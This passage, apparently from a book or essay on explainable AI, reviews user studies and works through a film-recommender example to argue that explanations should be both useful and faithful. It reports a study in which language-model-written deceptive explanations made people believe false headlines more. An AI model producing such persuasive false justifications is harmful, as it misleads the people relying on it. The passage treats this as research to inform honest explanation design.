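Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any claim. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied how such reasons affect the beliefs of 1,192 participants, who judged either news headlines or trivia. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers the 589 participants who judged headlines.

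Each participant rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

| Effect on belief, in points on the five-point scale | False headlines | True headlines |
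|---|---|---|
| A wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| The further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The wrong labels caused most of the harm, and the explanations increased it by a little over 40% in both cases. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were no less affected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed the headline slightly more after a deceptive explanation. But belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reason given did not support the label.

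Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or more emotional. A simpler possibility is that people were already partly right, so honest explanations mostly confirmed what they thought, while deceptive ones moved their ratings toward the other end of the scale.

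The experiment bears only indirectly on fidelity, because its explanations were false justifications about the news, not claims about how the AI system had classified it. It still shows why supporters of usefulness cannot assume that justifications are harmless just because they make no claim about the algorithm. For example, "X is a thriller, and you have liked thrillers" helps Ana only if X is a thriller.

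### Preferred explanations and wrong advice

Most AI advice isn't deceptive, but it is sometimes wrong, so people need to know when to follow it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied this with 102 people who judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. Most of them received advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

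Some people received advice without explanations. Others saw two types of explanation in turn. One showed four pictures of plates that the system had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. People could spot a mistake with either type, for instance if the system had misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries.

People were right 46% of the time without advice, 68% with advice, and 74% with advice and explanations. They also rated the system as more helpful when it gave explanations, so adding explanations to advice increased both perceived and actual usefulness.

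Of the people who compared both types of explanation, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients, 65% trusted them more and 68% found them more helpful.

| Share of correct answers | Lists of ingredients | Similar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 81% | 78% |
| When the advice was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People followed wrong advice in 52% of cases with the lists they preferred and in 37% with the pictures. Each question had only two possible answers, so a wrong answer after wrong advice means that the person followed it. When the advice was correct, the difference between lists and pictures was small enough to be due to chance.

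How much the preference costs depends on how often the advice is wrong. With a system that is right 75% of the time, the figures imply:

lists: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% = 72.8%

pictures: 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% = 74.3%

The gap is only 1.5 points, which fits the finding that overall accuracy did not differ significantly. If the system were right half the time, the pictures would lead by 6 points. The lists would lead if it were right more than about 83% of the time, provided their small advantage after correct advice is real. An average over many cases can therefore hide an explanation's failure to help people when the system is wrong.

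Preferences also depended on the task. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 other people to predict the system's answers instead of judging the food themselves, 62% preferred the pictures. Their accuracy was 64% with both types of explanation, so this task provided no evidence that one type would protect people better from bad advice. The pictures were also more popular among 11 people who thought aloud while judging the food, perhaps because talking made them pay closer attention to the explanations.

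Two explanations can therefore be equally useful for predicting a system but differ in how well they help people choose. Fidelity alone doesn't ensure better choices either. In the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, faithful highlights seemed to make people follow wrong advice more often.

Even when explanations improve people's decisions, the AI alone may do as well or better. In the food experiment, people with advice and explanations were right 74% of the time, and the system by itself was right 75% of the time. This seems to be common. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most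 involved much weaker systems than people use today.

### What supporters of usefulness can keep

Supporters of usefulness can reply that these experiments count only against perceived usefulness. If people are satisfied with empty explanations and prefer ones that don't help them spot bad advice, designers should measure decisions instead of relying on satisfaction surveys. Nothing in the evidence suggests that an explanation can be too useful for making decisions. The pension experiment even supports Miller, because Shymanski and colleagues followed his guidelines when they wrote the explanations that improved people's choices.

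The reply is right about the goal, but it weakens much of the evidence its supporters rely on. Most of the psychological experiments behind Miller's claim record which explanations people choose or rate highly, and so does the comparison of reasons on the dating site. If ratings are a poor guide to usefulness, those results show which explanations people prefer but give little reason to design explanations around those preferences.

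It also makes fidelity matter again for any decision about the system itself. The law students had to decide whether to deploy a model, so an explanation could help them only if it faithfully showed what the model used, however highly they rated it. The chess players only wanted to find better moves, so a true remark about the board was enough.

A survey takes minutes, but the results of a decision may take years to appear or never reach the designer. A bank does not find out whether its letter helped Ana with her next application to a competitor. Designers who cannot observe outcomes need something else to rely on, and engineers can test fidelity by changing the inputs, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. This is a reason to treat fidelity as a safeguard rather than as a goal that competes with usefulness.

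It is still disputed whether fidelity matters when an unfaithful explanation actually helps people. None of these experiments resolves this, because each either varied fidelity together with the amount of information in the explanations or did not vary fidelity at all.

### An experiment to separate the standards

A cleaner experiment would keep the explanation the same and change the algorithm. Researchers could build two film services that initially recommend the same films to the same people. One would choose films by genre and the other by the ratings of similar viewers. Half the users of each service would read "We recommended X because it is a thriller, and you have liked thrillers." The other half would read "We recommended X because viewers with your taste rated it highly." Each explanation would be faithful on only one service.

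Users of both services would see identical screens, so a sentence's fidelity could not affect how much they liked it. Fidelity could affect only what they could do.

Every participant would rate films first from the explanations and again after watching them, as in Bilgic and Mooney's test. Later, without warning, they would see a viewer's new ratings and predict which of two films the service would recommend next. The prediction task should be a surprise because people often find they need to understand a system long after reading its explanations. The table shows one set of invented results.

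| Sentence | What the service uses | Average size of error in first ratings | Correct predictions (50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "...it is a thriller" | Genre | 0.6 | 80% |
| "...it is a thriller" | Similar viewers | 0.6 | 40% |
| "...viewers with your taste" | Genre | 1.1 | 50% |
| "...viewers with your taste" | Similar viewers | 1.1 | 65% |

In this outcome, fidelity makes no difference to choosing a film, because a film's genre is equally informative on both services. It makes a large difference to predicting what the service will do, because people given the false sentence about thrillers do worse than if they had guessed. On the service that uses similar viewers, the unfaithful sentence would be best for choosing a film and the faithful one best for predicting the service. Someone would have to decide which task mattered more before using actual usefulness to choose between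 them.

If the faithful sentence instead led to better decisions on both tasks, designers would choose the same explanation whether they aimed for usefulness or fidelity. If the unfaithful sentence did better on both, supporters of fidelity could no longer argue that it protects people's decisions. They would have to argue that a service owes Ana a true account of what it did even when a false one would serve her better.

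## How to design an explanation that is both useful and true

A person's needs can decide which of the true reasons an explanation gives, but they can't make a false reason true. Designers can respect both standards by working in this order:

1. Establish who is asking and for what purpose.
2. Find the foil, the alternative the person has in mind.
3. List the causes the algorithm used.
4. Select the causes that made the difference and that the person does not already know.
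5. Put them into words.
6. Check the words against the algorithm.
7. Test whether people do better with the explanation.

Suppose Ana asks her film service why it recommended film X and not film Y. The ratings of X are the same as before, but the two viewers now disagree about Y. B rated it 0.5 below B's own average, and C rated it 1.0 above C's. Their opinions cancel out, so the prediction for Y is still 3.0:

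3.0 + (0.8 × −0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 3.0

X, at 4.0, leads by 1.0.

### Who is asking, and why

Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a bank of more than 50 questions that people ask about AI systems, drawn from interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications. The questions fall into nine categories, two of which are easy to confuse: why the system did not give a different result, and what would have to change to get one.

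If Ana asks "Why not Y?", she needs to hear about B, who liked X and not Y. If she asks "How could I get Y instead?", B's opinion doesn't help, because she can't change it. She can change her own ratings, which would change how similar she is to B and C. Y would rank above X if her taste matched C's more than twice as closely as B's.

A person's role doesn't fully determine why they need an explanation. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when starting to use it, but wants the reasons for a patient's score when treating that patient. If a designer misjudges the purpose, people will read a correct explanation and then ask what they are supposed to do with it.

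### Finding the foil

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that banks were where the money was. The question was why he robbed at all, but he explained why he chose banks over other places. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses his answer to introduce an experiment on how people work out an unstated foil, the alternative that the asker has in mind.

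One study gave 200 people 15 very short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room and someone asks why. One group chose the alternative the questioner had in mind, such as turning on the air conditioning instead. Three other groups judged the same alternatives without seeing the question, picking the one that could happen next, the one closest to what happened, or the one that could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead best matched the first group's choices, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

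For a film service, this suggests guessing the foil from what Ana would expect after seeing X at the top of her list, such as a film she has saved to watch later. But guesses are often wrong. Besch and Gerstenberg also tested four language models. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, picked people's most common foil in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives a likely example of how a wrong guess can make an explanation worse. His software explains the actions of agents that reason from explicit beliefs and goals. One agent, a robot, flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was designed for people who wondered why the robot had not tossed the pancake instead, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation in this case, and Winikoff thinks the mismatched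 foil may be the reason. He recommends letting people state the foil themselves, which Ana's service could do by letting her tap on Y. If the service guesses instead, Ana asking the same question again in different words is a sign that it guessed wrong.

### Listing the causes

Each viewer's effect on X's lead over Y is:

similarity × (deviation for X − deviation for Y) / total similarity

For B, this is 0.8 × (1.5 + 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.33.

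| Viewer | Effect on X | Effect on Y | Effect on X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +1.00 | −0.33 | +1.33 |
| C | 0 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Total | +1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |

The usual mistake at this stage is an incomplete list. For example, the service might move certain films up after calculating the predictions because it wants to promote them. A designer can detect an omission like this by adding up the listed effects. If they total 1.0 but X leads Y by much more than that in the final ranking score, the list is missing something that affected the ranking.

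Large learned models have no such convenient sum. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to score each item in a person's history by how much it favoured the top recommendation over another item in the top ten. Their software then removes the highest-scoring items, a tenth of the history at a time, until the recommender ranks the other item higher.

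In one example with an invented viewer, the recommender ranked *Alien* above *Braveheart*. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the viewer's history reversed the order. The history also contained *Apollo 13* and *Mission to Mars*, but these had much lower scores. The explanation "Because you like science fiction" would have sounded right but given the viewer a poor idea of which films mattered.

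Varasteh and colleagues tried several versions on film, music and image-sharing data, with two types of recommender. Their best version found a reversal for 77% to 92% of users. It had to remove an average of 7 to 24 items, with the highest average for films. Few users would want to read a list of 24 films, so the software would need to summarise it, and each summary would need its own check. The software also doesn't try every combination, so a shorter list may exist.

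Some recommendations have no personal reason behind them. Varasteh and colleagues point out that a recommender for a general American audience may rank *Barbie* above the Iranian art film *A Taste of Cherry* whatever the viewer has watched, because *Barbie* is very popular. An honest explanation would cite that popularity, since crediting the viewer's taste would be false.

### Selecting what to say

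Only B's opinions put X ahead, so the answer should focus on them. As before, it can omit Ana's own average. It can also omit that the service relies on viewers with similar taste if she already knows this.

C is harder to leave out, because C preferred Y. The omission is safe only if C could not have changed the result. B rated X two points higher than Y, which counts for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 toward X. C could offset at most 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, by giving Y five points and X one, so C could have tied the films but not put Y ahead. If B had preferred X by one point and C had preferred Y by three, however, Y would have won by 0.33, and an explanation that mentioned only B would have led Ana to expect the wrong film. This kind of error becomes visible when people who have read the explanation predict the results of cases in which the omitted factor varies.

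Winikoff's software automatically selects which parts of an explanation to give. One of his agents fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with better coffee is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the kind it would have to buy. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the software gives only two parts, that the agent has a card and that it prefers to use its own. Winikoff generated 1,000 random plans of this sort and found that contrastive explanations stopped getting much longer once full explanations had more than ten parts.

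### Wording and checking

Each of these sentences could appear under film X:

| Sentence | Result of comparing it with the calculation |
|---|---|
| "The viewer most like you preferred X to Y." | True, and it made the difference |
| "Viewers with your taste preferred X to Y." | False, because C preferred Y |
| "We put X above Y because you like thrillers." | False, because the calculation doesn't use genre |

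The two sentences differ by little more than a plural, and a copywriter or a language model could easily turn one into the other. Designers should therefore check the finished sentence as well as the list of causes it is based on.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose a rule for how far an explanation's wording may be simplified. Under their rule, leaving out steps or minor factors makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, as long as the rest is true of the system. A coarser description is also acceptable if it keeps what mattered to the decision and is labelled as approximate. Giving a reason the system did not use is never acceptable. As the stakes rise, designers may leave out less and must check explanations more strictly. The proposal draws on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, and Meske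 and colleagues have not tested whether it leads to better explanations.

For Ana's service, checking means changing one thing at a time and recalculating both predictions.

| Change | Film X | Film Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.0 | X |
| Remove B | 3.0 | 4.0 | Y |
| Remove C | 4.5 | 2.5 | X |
| B rates both films at B's average | 3.0 | 3.3 | Y |
| Relabel X as a comedy | 4.0 | 3.0 | X |

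Removing B reverses the order, so the sentence about the most similar viewer passes. The sentence about thrillers fails because changing the genre changes nothing. The fourth row tests the sentence about the viewer more exactly, because it keeps B in the calculation and removes only B's preference for X, which is the reason given in that sentence.

This kind of check can also reject a true explanation. Suppose a third viewer, D, is as similar to Ana as B is and gave both films the same ratings as B. Removing B now leaves X at 4.0 and Y at 3.0, because D's ratings have the same effect, and removing D instead gives the same result. Neither viewer seems to matter, but removing both reverses the order. When no single change has any effect, designers should suspect duplicate causes and remove them in groups, as the software by Varasteh and colleagues does.

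### When a justification is enough

Most people who open a film service are not trying to find out how it works. Before she presses play, Ana may only want to know that "X is a thriller, and you have liked thrillers." This kind of justification is acceptable when three conditions hold.

The stakes have to be low, so that a poor choice wastes an evening of Ana's time at most. Ana and the service both have to want her to enjoy the film. If a studio has paid the service to promote X, the sentence about thrillers may still be true, but it distracts her from the payment, which she would probably want to know about. The wording also has to present the sentence as a reason to like the film. A service could do this with two links, "Why you might like this" and "Why we recommended this", and check only the second against the algorithm. The first still needs to be checked against the facts about X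 and Ana.

Even then, a justification suits only some questions. If Ana wants to correct her recommendations or find out which of her data the service uses, she needs to know which factors the algorithm actually used.

The same is true of anyone who may want to contest a decision, and for credit the law often requires it. Meske and colleagues suggest that a loan officer could use technical scores to satisfy regulators and a more readable account to explain the decision to applicants. This is sensible only if the readable account names the same decisive factors. Applicants, who must decide whether to complain, reapply or give up, need those factors more than regulators do.

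### Testing contrastive explanations on people

An explanation can pass every check and still be useless, so researchers should also test whether it serves the purpose established at the start. If Ana is choosing a film, they could compare her rating before and after watching. If she wants to change her recommendations, they could see whether she succeeds. The food experiment showed that an easier task, such as predicting the system's output, is a poor substitute.

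Some studies of contrastive explanations look at what people prefer. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) examines the common assumption that these explanations are valuable in every context by studying laypeople's preferences across various AI-assisted decisions. Winikoff's results give some reason to doubt that assumption.

Winikoff compared contrastive explanations with full explanations and with no explanation. His 104 participants read about six situations, three involving the pancake robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations, preferred the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the other two. But people who received contrastive explanations reported more trust in both systems than those who received full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale.

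In two of the six situations, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

Both kinds of explanation came from the agent's actual reasoning, so the experiment tested how much of that reasoning to include. A shorter selection does not seem to have reduced trust. The experiment did not test whether people could do anything better afterwards. Winikoff also excluded 27 people because their answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent, which makes the results on trust a little less reliable.

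In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested a system that predicts the choice a person would probably make alone and explains how the AI's choice differs from it. In an experiment with 628 people, those who received these explanations became better at making decisions independently than those who received ordinary one-sided explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. This is the best evidence that looking for the foil, the alternative a person has in mind, is worthwhile. It also suggests that when people have not stated a foil, a good default is the choice they would have made themselves.

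### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller has since objected, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), that contrastive explanation only defends the system's choice. It gives reasons for the recommended option and against the others, so it doesn't help someone who suspects that another option is better find out whether it is.

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and then the reasons for it. Prudence asks what the reader is thinking of doing and gives evidence for and against it. At one of Miller's talks, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster, though the names themselves favour Prudence.

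Miller calls the second approach "evaluative AI". The system may narrow the options, but it doesn't have to recommend one. The user picks an option to examine, and the system lists the evidence for and against it. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, and the system highlights the three most likely. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. In one study he cites, trainee anaesthetists did best when they settled on an early idea and then looked for evidence against it.

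If Ana's service worked like this, it would tell her that B liked X much more than usual while C was lukewarm about it, and that C liked Y but B did not. She would also have to weigh C's preference for Y, which the contrastive answer could safely omit.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers measured the evidence from each feature of a house by its weight:

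weight = log (share of houses at this price with the feature / share of other houses with it)

For instance, if 60% of expensive houses are new, compared with 20% of other houses, newness has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against a high price.

One group saw the price the model predicted and the evidence about that price. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence about all three prices, also without the prediction. By design, the model was wrong about half the houses.

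| Average result | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The error score penalises people for being confident and wrong. Evidence on all three prices produced the best score without taking significantly longer, so the first test supported Miller's proposal, though by a small margin.

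The result depends on how often the model is wrong. People with evidence on all the prices agreed with wrong predictions 21 percentage points less often, but they also agreed with correct ones 7 points less often. If these rates stayed the same, showing the prediction would lead to more correct answers whenever the model was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction went on to find the right price.

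Evidence can also mislead people as badly as a recommendation. For one house, every feature supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the price was actually high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence", although the display faithfully showed how the model weighed the features and the error was in the model itself.

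A newer test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), found no significant difference in overall accuracy between people who received recommendations, people who received only evidence and people who had no help. The 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, and the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. People with only evidence were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those with only a recommendation.

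Benk and Miller did find that all three designs that included a recommendation lowered people's threshold for saying that a theme was present, meaning that they required less evidence. Adding an explanation did not prevent this. In an invented example, someone who detects 50% of the real themes and wrongly reports 2% of the false ones might, with a lower threshold, detect 69% and wrongly report 7%, without being any better at telling real themes from false ones. People who saw only evidence kept roughly the same threshold as those without help.

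Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", and it could lead a forensic analyst looking for a suspect to make more false accusations. But participants without help were very cautious, so a lower threshold also meant missing fewer real themes. Whether the shift is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions where the stakes are medium or high, the person is accountable for the result, and there is time to explore the options. He expects it to take more mental effort and to be less popular. Few people would want to weigh evidence for and against every film they are recommended.

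It would suit the loan officer at Ana's bank much better, because the officer has a decision to make and may need to question the model's recommendation. Once the bank has refused Ana's application, she has no options left to weigh, but she still needs to know why it refused her when it approved other people.
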